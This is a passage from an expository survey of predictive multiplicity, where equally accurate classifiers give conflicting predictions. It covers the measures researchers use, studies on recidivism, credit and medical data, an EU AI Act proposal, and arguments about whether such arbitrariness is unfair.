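The resulting classifiers need not be equally accurate, which is the main difference from multiplicity at a fixed score. Observational multiplicity concerns classifiers that come from the same procedure, whatever their scores, while a multiplicity class depends on scores alone. In the example, the scores on the training data varied substantially between draws, so a narrow tolerance could exclude some of the three classifiers. George and colleagues argue that all three are still equally justified, because a developer's reason for trusting a classifier on new cases is the procedure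 that produced it. The arbitrariness also has a different source, since it comes from which borrowers happened to default rather than from a developer's choice of which member of a multiplicity class to deploy.

George and colleagues define a person's regret as the variance of their predicted probability when all the training outcomes are redrawn. Regret is highest for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few similar cases in the data. To see why, suppose a lender predicts the repayment rate observed among m past applicants with identical records, each of whom repays with probability p. The regret for someone in that group is p(1 − p)/m, and its square root is how much the prediction typically varies.

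| True repayment probability | Similar applicants | Typical variation in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 5 points |
| 90% | 25 | 6 points |
| 90% | 100 | 3 points |

These variations can reverse decisions. If a group's true repayment probability is 55% and a lender approves only groups in which more than half of 25 past applicants repaid, the lender would refuse the whole group in about 31% of random samples.

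No one can measure regret directly, since a bank can't make the same past loan again to see whether the borrower repays this time. George and colleagues instead fit a model, treat its predicted probabilities as true, and repeatedly generate new outcomes from them and refit the model. Errors in the first model's probabilities therefore affect the estimate. For example, if the first model wrongly assigned everyone a probability of 0 or 1, the generated outcomes would be the same every time and the estimated regret would be zero.

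### Does better accuracy remove disagreement?

Two equally accurate classifiers can disagree about a share of people no larger than twice their error rate, which suggests that disagreement should disappear as accuracy improves. Two classifiers with an error rate of 25% can disagree about up to half of all people, but two with an error rate of 1% can disagree about at most 2%. In noisy problems, however, no classifier can have an error rate close to zero, so the bound alone can't show that disagreement disappears.

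Black and colleagues use a different comparison, with the best possible predictor, which statisticians call the Bayes optimal predictor. For each combination of recorded facts, it predicts whichever class is more likely. It still makes errors when the less likely outcome occurs, and no rule that uses the same facts can have a lower error rate. Call its error rate R, and suppose the more likely class always has a probability of at least ½ + c. A classifier that departs from the best prediction in a case then raises its chance of error there by at least 2c. If its overall error rate is L, it can depart from the best predictor on at most a share (L − R)/(2c) of cases. Two such classifiers can each depart on different cases, so

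share of disagreements ≤ (L − R)/c.

As L approaches R, this limit approaches zero even if R is large. Classifiers close to the best possible accuracy must therefore make nearly the same predictions. The exception is cases with a true probability of exactly one half, where either prediction is equally good and two optimal classifiers may still differ.

Black and colleagues believe that real models are far enough from the best predictor to allow substantial disagreement. In a noisy problem, even a small gap in accuracy is enough. Suppose the more likely outcome has a probability of 60% for everyone. The best predictor is then right 60% of the time. A classifier that is right 58% of the time differs from it on 10% of cases, because each departure lowers the chance of being right from 60% to 40%. Two such classifiers can disagree about up to 20% of people. Since developers don't know R, they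 usually can't tell how close their models are to the best predictor.

#### Why more flexible models can disagree more

The rest of Black and colleagues' argument concerns how developers improve accuracy. They consider all the classifiers that a training process might produce, and the majority prediction among them for each person. Bias is the share of people for whom the majority prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance is how often a classifier differs from the majority, on average. Black and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement between two random classifiers lies between half and twice the variance. With two classes, the lower limit is the variance itself. If a share q of the classifiers is in the minority about someone, two random classifiers disagree about that person with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because q is at most one half.

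A more flexible family of models usually has less bias, because it can represent more complicated patterns. But its members depend more on the particular training data and random choices, so its variance may be higher. A developer who accepts more variance to improve accuracy may therefore get classifiers that disagree more often.

An invented example shows that this is compatible with the bound. Suppose the recorded facts fully determine each outcome. Every training run of a rigid family produces the same classifier, which is wrong about 25% of people. Each run of a flexible family produces a classifier that is wrong about a new random 10%.

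| | Rigid family | Flexible family |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 25% | 10% |
| Bias | 25% | 0% |
| Variance | 0% | 10% |
| Expected disagreement between two runs | 0% | 18% |
| Maximum disagreement (twice the error rate) | 50% | 20% |

Moving to the flexible family lowers the maximum possible disagreement from 50% to 20% but raises the actual disagreement from 0% to 18%, so the maximum doesn't predict how much two classifiers will disagree. If the developer had instead gained accuracy by collecting more data, which tends to reduce variance, actual disagreement would probably have fallen along with the maximum.

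Lockfisch and colleagues tested whether larger networks disagree more. For each of five kinds of medical image, they trained 50 networks with 5.3 million adjustable parameters and 50 with 19.5 million, again varying only the starting weights of the last layer. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound images, the larger networks were on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The share of images on which all 50 networks agreed also rose, by 9.9 points for the scans and 12.8 for the ultrasound images. On the other three kinds, accuracy and the share with full agreement each changed by less than a point.

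Lockfisch and colleagues present this result as contrary to Black and colleagues. It contradicts the simple rule that larger models disagree more, but not the theorem, which ties disagreement to variance rather than size. Even the smaller networks had far more parameters than training images, and in that range making a network larger doesn't necessarily increase variance. The experiment also left out most sources of variance, including changes in the training data.

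Sokol and colleagues warn that small gains in accuracy may change which people classifiers disagree about, even if the share of such people stays almost the same. Lockfisch and colleagues saw this on chest X-rays. Accuracy and overall agreement were nearly the same for both sizes of network, but about 5% of the images switched between full agreement and disagreement.

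## How many people receive conflicting predictions?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a conflict. Lockfisch and colleagues reported the share of medical images on which all 50 networks agreed, so a single differing prediction was enough to exclude an image. They could also have measured how many predictions would change if a hospital swapped one network for another, or how likely two networks were to disagree about a particular image. These measures can give very different results for the same set of classifiers.

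### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx and colleagues begin with the classifier a developer would normally deploy, f₀, and the Rashomon set R_δ around it. They then define two measures for a group of n people:

ambiguity = (number of people i for whom f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ) for at least one f in R_δ) / n

discrepancy = the largest value, over all f in R_δ, of (number of people i for whom f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)) / n

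Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction depends on which model the developer picks. Marx and colleagues think these people should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched from the chosen model to another equally accurate one. It can't be larger than ambiguity, because everyone whose prediction changes in that switch is also counted in ambiguity.

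Self-consistency describes one person's situation. Cooper and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for models that a single learning procedure produces from different training samples. Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend it to any finite set of classifiers. A set of K classifiers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and

self-consistency for x = (number of pairs that agree about x) / (K(K − 1)/2).

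This is the probability that two different classifiers drawn at random from the set make the same prediction for x.

Suppose the lender in the four-cell example has deployed classifier a. All four cells are disputable, so every applicant's decision could change and ambiguity is 100%. Any two of the classifiers give different predictions for 50 applicants, so discrepancy is 50%. For each applicant, three classifiers give the same prediction and one gives the opposite, so three of the six pairs of classifiers agree and self-consistency is 0.5.

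Frohnapfel and colleagues describe individual cases with a simpler number, the conflict ratio, which is the share of classifiers that make the minority prediction. It ranges from 0 when all classifiers agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. It is 0.25 for every loan applicant.

The measures can diverge sharply. Take 100 people and 100 classifiers, each wrong about a different person and right about everyone else.

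| | Four loan classifiers | 100 classifiers with one error each |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 100% | 100% |
| Discrepancy | 50% | 2% |
| Average self-consistency | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Conflict ratio for each person | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In both sets, every person receives conflicting predictions. In the second set, however, 99 of the 100 classifiers agree about each person, and replacing one classifier with another changes the predictions for only two people.

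### How researchers find the conflicts

Infinitely many linear classifiers may fall within the tolerance, so researchers can't check them one at a time. For each person, Marx and colleagues instead search for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses f₀'s prediction. If its error rate is within the tolerance, the person counts as ambiguous. Otherwise, no classifier in the set can reverse the prediction. Each search also gives the smallest tolerance at which the person becomes ambiguous, so one round of searches is enough to calculate ambiguity at every tolerance.

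In the loan example, classifier a refuses applicants in (0,0). The best linear classifier that approves them, d, is just as accurate, so these applicants are ambiguous even at zero tolerance. But suppose the lender instead uses decision trees with two questions and deploys the one that is right about everyone. Any tree that approves one applicant in (0,0) must approve all 25, since their records are identical, and its accuracy drops to 75%. Ambiguity is therefore zero at any tolerance below 25 percentage points.

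Computing discrepancy requires only one search per tolerance, to find the classifier within that tolerance that disagrees with f₀ about the most people.

Marx and colleagues write both searches as integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. When they search for the best classifier that reverses a prediction, a variable for each person is 1 if the classifier is wrong about them and 0 if it is right. A solver divides the possible solutions into branches and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best solution so far. The answer is provably optimal if the solver finishes, and if it runs out of time, it still gives an upper and a lower limit on the optimal value.

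Ordinary training software offers no such guarantee. It usually minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, and a classifier that is close to optimal on the substitute may not have close to the lowest error rate.

TreeFarms, an algorithm that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, can list the whole set for decision trees with few leaves when all the recorded facts are yes/no.

For most other model families, researchers have to train many models and keep a sample of those that score well enough. A sample can show that a conflict exists, but it can't rule one out. If 1% of the models that training might produce give someone a different prediction from the rest, a sample of 50 independently trained models will include none of them about 60% of the time. With 500 models, that happens less than 1% of the time. Measured ambiguity can therefore rise but not fall as researchers add models to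 the sample.

### Predicting rearrest in the United States

Marx and colleagues applied their exact search to eight data sets on recidivism and failure to appear in court. Two came from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The other six came from US Department of Justice studies of felony defendants and released prisoners. The data sets had between 5,380 and 114,522 records, with about 20 facts per record. Marx and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on these records and did not test COMPAS itself. The best of these classifiers were wrong about 31% to 38% of the training cases.

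Among classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest error rate, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across data sets. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

The competitor that changed the most predictions on the COMPAS data had an error rate of 33.6% on the training data, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. On held-out cases, its error rate was 1.1 points higher than the baseline's, and it changed 15% of predictions. Conflicts also occurred without any loss of accuracy. For one person who the baseline predicted would be rearrested, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that made the opposite prediction and had the same error rates as the baseline, to a tenth of a point, on both the training data and the held-out cases.

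To see what a developer might find without special tools, Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 logistic regressions with standard software, varying only the settings that penalise large weights. In this sample, ambiguity was 10%, less than a quarter of what the exact search found, and discrepancy was 7%. They conclude that developers can use such samples to detect conflicts but not to certify that there are none.

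These figures cover only reversals of a yes/no prediction. Many real systems give a probability instead, and two models can agree on every yes/no prediction while giving the same person risks of 9% and 40%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) counts a conflict when the estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. It uses logistic regression on seven data sets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The table shows results for three of these data sets, with a 1% tolerance on the training loss and a conflict defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points.

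| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For nearly every patient in the apnoea data, at least one competing model would change the estimated risk by 20 points or more. But no single model the researchers found would do so for more than 1.2% of patients, so a hospital that switched to one of these models would have seen few large changes.

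Watson-Daniels and colleagues also examined who was most likely to receive conflicting predictions. Ambiguity was high for people whose baseline risk was near 50% and low for people whose records matched many others. In artificial data, it rose from 1% to 21% as the two classes became harder to separate. Unusual cases were less likely to receive conflicting predictions if they were far from the boundary between the classes.

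### Models that developers had already built

Researchers who search for conflicting predictions may find models that no developer would have built. To avoid this, Sokol and colleagues used existing results from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning experiments. They took the type of model that performed best on each of the three data sets introduced earlier, all popular in fairness research.

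| Data set | Type of model | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | gradient-boosted trees | 442 |
| German Credit | random forest | 102,306 |
| Adult | AdaBoost with decision trees | 411 |

Each run divided the data into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Sokol and colleagues compared models tested on the same part and grouped them by accuracy. They required exactly equal accuracy for the two credit data sets but used rounded accuracy for much of the analysis of Adult. Their version of discrepancy compares any two models in a group, while Marx and colleagues' version compares each model with a deployed one. The maximum can therefore be up to twice as large under Sokol and colleagues' version, since two models may differ from the deployed one on different cases.

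In the split examined most closely, the most accurate models on each credit data set made identical predictions. Conflicts appeared at slightly lower accuracy. On Credit Approval, 36 models with 93% accuracy produced 12 different sets of predictions for the same 69 people. On Adult, the 25 most accurate models spanned 16 accuracy levels and disagreed about 586 of the 4,885 people, or 12%.

Ambiguity rose steeply as accuracy fell, and its peak ranged from 40% to 90% across the three data sets. Discrepancy varied widely within groups. Developers could often have switched between two equally accurate models without changing any predictions, but other switches would have changed them for a substantial share of people.

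The peaks occur at accuracy levels that the same kind of model could exceed, so they don't show what happens to people judged by the best available model. Sokol and colleagues reply that developers may not know that their model falls short of the best. The agreement at the highest accuracy levels is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenML users choose which runs to upload, and a group of identical predictions might come from many runs with nearly the same settings.

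### A prison risk assessment in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, which has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. It uses 43 facts, such as age at the first offence and level of education, to classify each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Prison staff use the result in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

With help from researchers at Catalonia's Department of Justice, Singh and Castillo built a data set of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. They trained new models to replace the current one. Each model adds up whole-number points and predicts recidivism if the total is above a threshold. They required that a worse value on any fact could never lower the score, so that progress in rehabilitation could not count against a prisoner. From ten starting points, they searched for other models within one percentage point of the best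 error rate found. This error rate gave equal weight to errors about recidivists and non-recidivists. They kept the models with the smallest differences in error rates between groups.

This gave them 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two random models gave the same prediction for 91% of these people. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. Conflicting predictions were concentrated among people with scores near the threshold. Even so, the models varied considerably in the points they assigned to the same facts.

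#### How low could agreement have been?

To put the 91% in context, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest average self-consistency that a set of classifiers can have, given its average error rate L. Let K be the number of classifiers and μ = KL the average number that are wrong about a person. Let r be the fractional part of μ, so that r = 0.3 if μ = 27.3. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − r(1 − r)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

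If k of the K classifiers are wrong about someone, k(K − k) pairs of classifiers disagree about that person, because two classifiers disagree only if one is right and the other wrong. For a fixed total number of errors, the total number of disagreements is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people, so that k differs by at most one from person to person, and smallest when the classifiers are all wrong about the same people.

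In the loan example, K is 4 and L is 25%, so μ is 1 and r is 0. The formula gives 1 − (1 × 3)/6 = 0.5, which equals the observed value because every applicant is misclassified by exactly one classifier. If all four classifiers had been wrong about the same 25 applicants, their accuracy would still have been 75%, but self-consistency would have been 1. With two classifiers and an error rate of at most one half, the formula becomes 1 − 2L, which matches the earlier result that the rate at which a tied pair can disagree is at most twice the error rate.

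Singh and Castillo's first scoring systems, built before they searched for smaller group differences, were wrong about 35% of people in the test set. If the 78 models had the same average error rate, the lowest possible average agreement would be about 54%. The observed average was 91%, so the models made many of their errors about the same people.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent difference between the 44% ambiguity on the COMPAS data and the 91% average agreement in Catalonia comes from expressing the results in different terms.

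| Comparison | Share of people with any conflict | Disagreement between two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rearrest data, exact search of linear classifiers | 44% | 17% (largest difference from the baseline) |
| COMPAS rearrest data, sample of logistic regressions | 10% | 7% (largest difference from the baseline) |
| RisCanvi, 78 scoring systems | about 30% | 9% (average over all pairs) |

About 30% of people in the RisCanvi study received conflicting predictions, within the 4% to 53% range reported by Marx and colleagues. The 9% disagreement is an average over pairs of classifiers, and the 17% is the disagreement between the baseline and the competing classifier that differed most from it.

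The remaining gap may reflect how thoroughly the researchers searched. On the COMPAS data, moving from a sample to an exact search raised ambiguity from 10% to 44%. The 78 RisCanvi models are also a sample, from a solver that ran out of time before proving any result optimal. Singh and Castillo say that their figure depends on their training procedure, and they leave open whether any acceptable model would reverse a given person's prediction. The 30% is therefore a minimum for the models they would accept. Average agreement is less sensitive to the number of models, and it stayed high when they drew random subsets of 5 to 25.

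Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements also contributed. Each risk factor had to affect a model's predictions in the expected direction, and error rates had to be similar across groups, which ruled out some equally accurate models. Marx and colleagues required only that classifiers stay within the limit on errors. Neither study tested this explanation by adding or removing the requirements on the same data.

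Error rates can't explain the difference between these two studies, because the models in both were wrong about roughly a third of people. They do help explain the results on Credit Approval, where a model with 93% accuracy makes five errors in 69 cases, so two such models can disagree about at most ten people. The family of classifiers also matters. In the loan example with no tolerance, all applicants are ambiguous under linear classifiers, but none are under trees with two questions. Sokol and colleagues suspect that AdaBoost's flexibility contributed to the conflicts on Adult, but could not confirm it.

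### Unequal burdens

Conflicting predictions may also affect some groups more than others. On the COMPAS data for violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction depended on the choice of model, was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a different order among groups when they predicted the risk of rearrest for any crime and counted changes of at least 20 percentage points. Ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Which group is more affected can therefore depend on the outcome a developer predicts and on what counts as a conflict, so a result for one system may not hold for another.

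Group size is one possible cause. In an experiment with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues gave two groups different patterns, so that a model had to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the smaller group had much higher ambiguity.

An overall error tolerance that looks strict may be very loose for a small minority. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a model can misclassify an additional 20% of its members while the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. For a group that makes up half of the data, the same tolerance allows additional errors on only 2% of its members.

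### Measuring conflict in practice

Exact searches work only for certain model families, so most developers would need to sample models instead. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a fairly small sample can be enough if developers vary the models in the right way.

They first tested this on artificial data in which half the cases came from a region where the two classes overlapped completely, so equally good models should split about evenly there. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees with varied settings on the same 8,000 cases, but the trees behaved so similarly in the overlap that the resulting estimate of conflict was far too low. Using only 200 trees, each trained on its own random draw of 800 of those cases, gave a much better estimate. Results on US census data were similar, although the tolerance of ten percentage points was much wider than in the studies of recidivism.

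Next, they compared samples with the complete sets that TreeFarms lists. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 sampled trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, while the full set of over two million gave 52%. Marx and colleagues' sample had given only 10%, when the full figure was 44%. The two studies used different model families, but the contrast suggests that a sample is much more informative when the training data is varied as well as the settings.

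Frohnapfel and colleagues also counted only people whose conflict ratio exceeded a threshold, a measure they call δ-ambiguity. Here δ is the threshold, not the tolerance. Estimates of this measure from samples were too high on two data sets and too low on a third, partly because TreeFarms counts every tree equally, whereas ordinary training produces some trees more often than others. Any measure based on randomly drawn classifiers, including self-consistency, depends on how one draws them.

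#### A proposal for the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to use these measures to comply with the AI Act. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. Where appropriate, they must also tell deployers, the organisations that use the systems, how they perform for such persons. The Act does not specify how to measure this. Under the proposal, a provider would keep a small number of alternative models with similar accuracy and give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case. If the ratio was high, the deployer would involve a person instead of relying on the automated prediction.

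The tool would work without the true outcome, so a deployer could use it on a job applicant before anyone knew how well the applicant would do the job. Frohnapfel and colleagues present it as one possible way to comply, and they acknowledge that checking every individual goes beyond deployers' current obligations. The Act's full wording refers to specific persons or groups of persons, so a provider might argue that accuracy figures for groups are enough. The European standards for assessing performance were not yet finished when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote.

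A low conflict ratio does not mean that the predictions are correct. If the 78 RisCanvi models were wrong about 35% of people on average and disagreed about only 30%, then at least 5% of people must have received a wrong prediction from all 78.

#### Auditing with several models

Sinjini Banerjee, Tim Marrinan and Anand Sarwate address this difficulty in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They study systems that send doubtful cases to a human expert, and they measure both how many errors escape review and how many correct predictions the expert reviews unnecessarily. Their consistency score for a case is

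|average predicted probability − ½| − average change in the models' predictions when the input changes slightly.

If several models give an average probability of 0.80, and small changes to the input shift their predictions by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The system sends the case to the expert if the score is below a chosen threshold. The second term matters because models can agree about a case even when a slight change in the input would alter their predictions.

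For each of several tasks, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of a language model and kept 100 whose error rates were within three percentage points of the lowest. They then drew smaller groups from the 100 at random. When the task was to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning, about 40% of the incorrect predictions went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. Groups of ten models achieved most of the improvement.

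The improvement requires more expert review. Banerjee and colleagues chose thresholds that let the share of cases sent to an expert exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points. On the sentence task, where the full set of models was wrong about 17% of the time, an expert might have to review almost a third of all cases. Even then, some errors on which the models confidently agreed would go unnoticed.

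## Is it unfair to decide a case with one classifier when an equally accurate one disagrees?

Conflicting predictions show that a decision could have gone the other way. They don't show that anyone has been wronged. Black and colleagues express the complaint as a question that an unsuccessful applicant might ask: why did the lender use the model that refuses me, when an equally accurate one would have approved me? As an argument, it runs as follows:

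1. The lender's reason for using this classifier is its accuracy.
2. Another classifier is just as accurate and would approve me.
3. A reason that supports two classifiers equally can't justify refusing someone whom only one of them refuses.

Therefore, the lender has not justified refusing me.

The argument shows that a reason is missing, but not that the refusal was a mistake or that the lender must approve the loan. It also doesn't determine which classifier the lender should use. In the four-cell example, applicants in (1,0) can make the argument if the lender deploys classifier b, but if the lender switches to c, applicants in (0,1) can make it instead.

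### Testing the premises

The first premise is often only partly true. A lender that prefers b to a because defaults cost more than lost customers can give applicants in (1,1), whom a would have approved, a reason beyond accuracy. It has no such reason to give applicants in (1,0), because b and c tie on every measure computed from the confusion matrix. According to Black and colleagues, people used to consider accuracy a sufficient reason because they assumed that only one model could be the most accurate.

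American credit law requires a lender to justify its choice of model only if someone alleges disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a legally protected group. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act do require lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but Black and colleagues point out that these reasons explain a single decision without justifying the lender's method. Even so, Black and colleagues see the duty to explain as indirect pressure to have good reasons, since an implausible explanation may lead applicants to question the whole method.

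The second premise is open to doubt because equal scores on 100 validation cases are weak evidence of equal accuracy. It also depends on which family of classifiers is considered. Black and colleagues suggest that, in theory, an equally accurate model that would reverse a given person's prediction always exists, even if nobody could find it in practice. This is true only if the family is wide enough. In the loan example, the best two-question decision tree has no such alternative.

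In a very flexible family, it is too easy to find an equally accurate classifier that disagrees. A new applicant is not in the validation set, so the lender could add an exception for that one person without changing the classifier's score. But the lender never had as good a reason to deploy a classifier with that exception. A rival classifier should therefore count only if the lender could equally well have chosen it. Sokol and colleagues say a rival must meet every restriction that the developer placed on the family. They imagine applicants, or an oversight body with access to the necessary data, trying to build one. Developers may resist releasing that data because it contains trade secrets.

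The third premise is the most contestable. A shopper who needs milk is justified in taking one of two identical cartons, although nothing favours that carton over the other. A lender could similarly reply that it needed a classifier and took one of the best. But somebody's loan depends on the lender's choice, so the premise rests on the moral claim that the lender owes the applicant a reason for a choice that decided their case.

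### Cross-model fairness

Sokol and colleagues propose a standard under which the complaint could not arise. A classifier f in the multiplicity class F_ε is cross-model fair towards a group of people if

f(x) = f′(x) for every f′ in F_ε and every person x in the group.

Either every member of the class meets the definition or none does, even though the definition refers to a single classifier. If f agrees with every other member about everyone in the group, then the other members also agree with each other, so all of them meet it. If two members disagree about someone, every member disagrees with one of those two, so none meets it. A developer therefore can't achieve cross-model fairness by picking a different member. They have to change the class, for instance by narrowing the family, or decide disputed cases with a rule that may lie outside the class, such as the most-favourable rule.

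Most other standards of fairness apply to a single classifier. Individual fairness requires it to treat similar people alike, and parity between groups requires it to have similar approval or error rates across groups.

| Standard | What it compares | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | Two similar people | The classifier |
| Parity between groups | Two groups' rates of approval or error | The classifier |
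| Cross-model fairness | Two equally accurate classifiers | The person |

A classifier can meet the first two standards and fail the third. Suppose each cell in the loan example contains 10 women and 15 men. Classifier b treats applicants with identical records the same way and approves 25% of the women and 25% of the men. But it is not cross-model fair towards any of the 100 applicants, because another classifier in the class decides each applicant's case the opposite way. Conversely, if every classifier in a class approved men and refused women with otherwise identical records, all of them would be cross-model fair.

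Cross-model fairness has a practical advantage over individual fairness, which needs a measure of how similar two people are. Such measures are hard to define, and cross-model fairness doesn't need one because it only compares the predictions that different models give the same person.

Because the standard ignores true outcomes, it does not guarantee correct decisions. If every classifier in a class wrongly refuses someone, the refusal still counts as cross-model fair. A lender could also meet the standard by declaring a family that contains only b, without helping the applicants in (1,0). The standard therefore protects people only if the lender can defend its restrictions on the family. Sokol and colleagues recommend restrictions that fit the process behind the data, such as requiring predictions to move in a sensible direction whenever a particular fact changes.

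They accept that their standard places most of the burden on developers, who become responsible for disagreements with classifiers they may not know exist. They defend this by arguing that the people being judged have little power compared with the organisations that collect the data and build the models. They add that the effort may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

### Does Blackstone's ratio apply to credit?

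Sokol and colleagues also argue for resolving disagreement in favour of the person being classified. They cite the presumption of innocence and the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. They compare equally accurate classifiers to jurors and say that, without a unanimous verdict, the evidence is not convincing enough to justify the unfavourable outcome.

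If the maxim is a claim about costs, it implies a standard of proof. Suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let p be the probability of guilt. Convicting has the lower expected cost only if

10(1 − p) < p, or p > 10/11, which is about 91%.

To apply the same ratio to credit, suppose that refusing someone who would repay is ten times as bad as approving someone who would default. If p is now the probability of repayment, the lender should approve whenever

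1 − p < 10p, or p > 1/11, which is about 9%.

A lender that applied Blackstone's ratio would have to approve applicants with a 90% chance of default. But one that considers a wrongful approval three times as bad as a wrongful refusal would approve only applicants with more than a 75% chance of repaying. Blackstone's ratio doesn't establish which error is worse in lending, so anyone who wants lenders to give applicants the benefit of the doubt has to argue separately that wrongful refusals are worse.

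Punishment also differs from credit because the state inflicts a harm and has to prove that the person deserves it, whereas a loan applicant asks for a benefit and nobody presumes that they will repay. A wrong approval may hurt the applicant too, since default damages their credit record. In hiring, favouring one candidate usually means rejecting another, while acquitting one defendant does not convict anyone else. Even parole, which Sokol and colleagues use as an example, is only partly comparable to a criminal trial, because a court has already found the prisoner guilty.

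The comparison with jurors is also weak because a jury has a fixed size, while the number of classifiers depends on what the developer includes in the family. If 100 classifiers are each wrong about a different person, each of those people has at least one dissenting classifier, however clear their case. Sokol and colleagues recognise the problem of a single favourable classifier opposed by an overwhelming majority, and suggest that the proportion of classifiers on each side and the reasons for each prediction may be informative.

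### Is disagreement just uncertainty?

A sceptic may accept the measurements of disagreement but deny that they reveal unfairness. On this view, conflicting predictions show that the available evidence does not settle a case. The lender still has to decide, and a decision under uncertainty is not unfair merely because it could have gone the other way. Disagreement is a useful warning, like a predicted probability close to one half, but applicants who receive conflicting predictions have no more grounds for complaint than other borderline applicants.

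In their systematic review, Ganesh and colleagues treat uncertainty and multiplicity as related but distinct. They measure uncertainty by averaging the predictions of all possible models, weighting each by its plausibility given the training data, and calculating how far the average is from a definite answer. For multiplicity, they make the same calculation using only the models in the Rashomon set. They say uncertainty is the more useful concept when outcomes are noisy, because comparing several good models then adds little.

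Equally accurate classifiers can all agree on a case even when its outcome is uncertain. Suppose 45% of applicants with a certain record would repay a loan, and every equally accurate classifier refuses them all. These applicants can't complain about which of these classifiers the lender chose, although the lender wrongly refuses nearly half of them.

Equally accurate classifiers can also disagree when the evidence is conclusive. In the loan example, the disagreement would disappear if the lender allowed decision trees. An applicant in (1,0) whom b refuses can reply that the evidence settles their case, but the lender chose a family of rules that can't make full use of it.

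So the sceptic is right about some disputed cases and wrong about others, and a developer has to investigate whether better data or a different model family would resolve them. Where the uncertainty is real, the sceptic has shown only that refusing the loan may be reasonable. The lender still has to decide who bears the risk of error, and that decision can be unfair.

### Is anyone entitled to a different classifier?

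In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law professor Pauline Kim argues that a prediction problem has no single correct model. She asks whether developers discriminate against white people when they take race into account to prevent bias against Black people. Suppose an employer replaces a draft model with an equally accurate one that is less biased. A white candidate whom only the draft would have selected might claim to have lost a job because of race. Kim replies that developers make many choices before any model exists, and different choices would have produced different predictions. The draft is therefore not a clear baseline, and the candidate can't necessarily claim a right to its results.

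Black and colleagues read this argument more broadly, as implying that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. If so, the unsuccessful loan applicant has no claim to the classifier that would have approved them. They accept this, but observe that choosing by accuracy does not require anyone to receive a particular prediction either.

Their reply is sound as far as it goes, because the complaint assumes only a right to a reason, not a right to a favourable classifier. If several families have equally strong claims to one public flat, none is entitled to it, but each could object if an official gave it away without thinking. Kim's employer also differs from the lender in that it chooses the second model because that model is less biased, while a lender that happens to deploy b instead of c may have no reason for its choice.

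In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) deny that private employers and lenders generally owe people even a reason of this kind. They consider what someone might mean by calling a decision arbitrary, and argue that in each sense any wrong comes from something other than the arbitrariness itself.

If "arbitrary" means unpredictable, an applicant who relied on an employer's announced criteria may have a grievance, but it comes from that reliance, not from a general right to predictable decisions. If "arbitrary" means unconstrained by rules, the word hardly describes an algorithm, which follows rules. Applicants may want a rule they can understand, but explanations serve other purposes, such as exposing the use of race, correcting false data and showing people how to improve their chances.

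Creel and Hellman think "arbitrary" most plausibly means that a decision does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. By this standard, a lender that uses an accurate classifier to make money is not acting arbitrarily, even when the classifier is wrong about a particular applicant. An employer who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is probably acting arbitrarily, but Creel and Hellman argue that candidates have no right to a more sensible method. They conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral concern unless some other right makes it one.

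This directly challenges the third premise, although Creel and Hellman name criminal justice as a setting where other rights do require non-arbitrary decisions. Their argument is therefore compatible with Sokol and colleagues' complaint about parole, but not with the corresponding complaint about a single private loan.

Black and colleagues respond that American credit law aims to prevent arbitrary decisions by private lenders even if the applicant can borrow elsewhere. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act partly to protect consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in credit reports. This shows that lawmakers cared about careless decisions, but it does not refute Creel and Hellman, who can explain the duties the law imposes by the other purposes those duties serve.

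### When the same classifier decides everywhere

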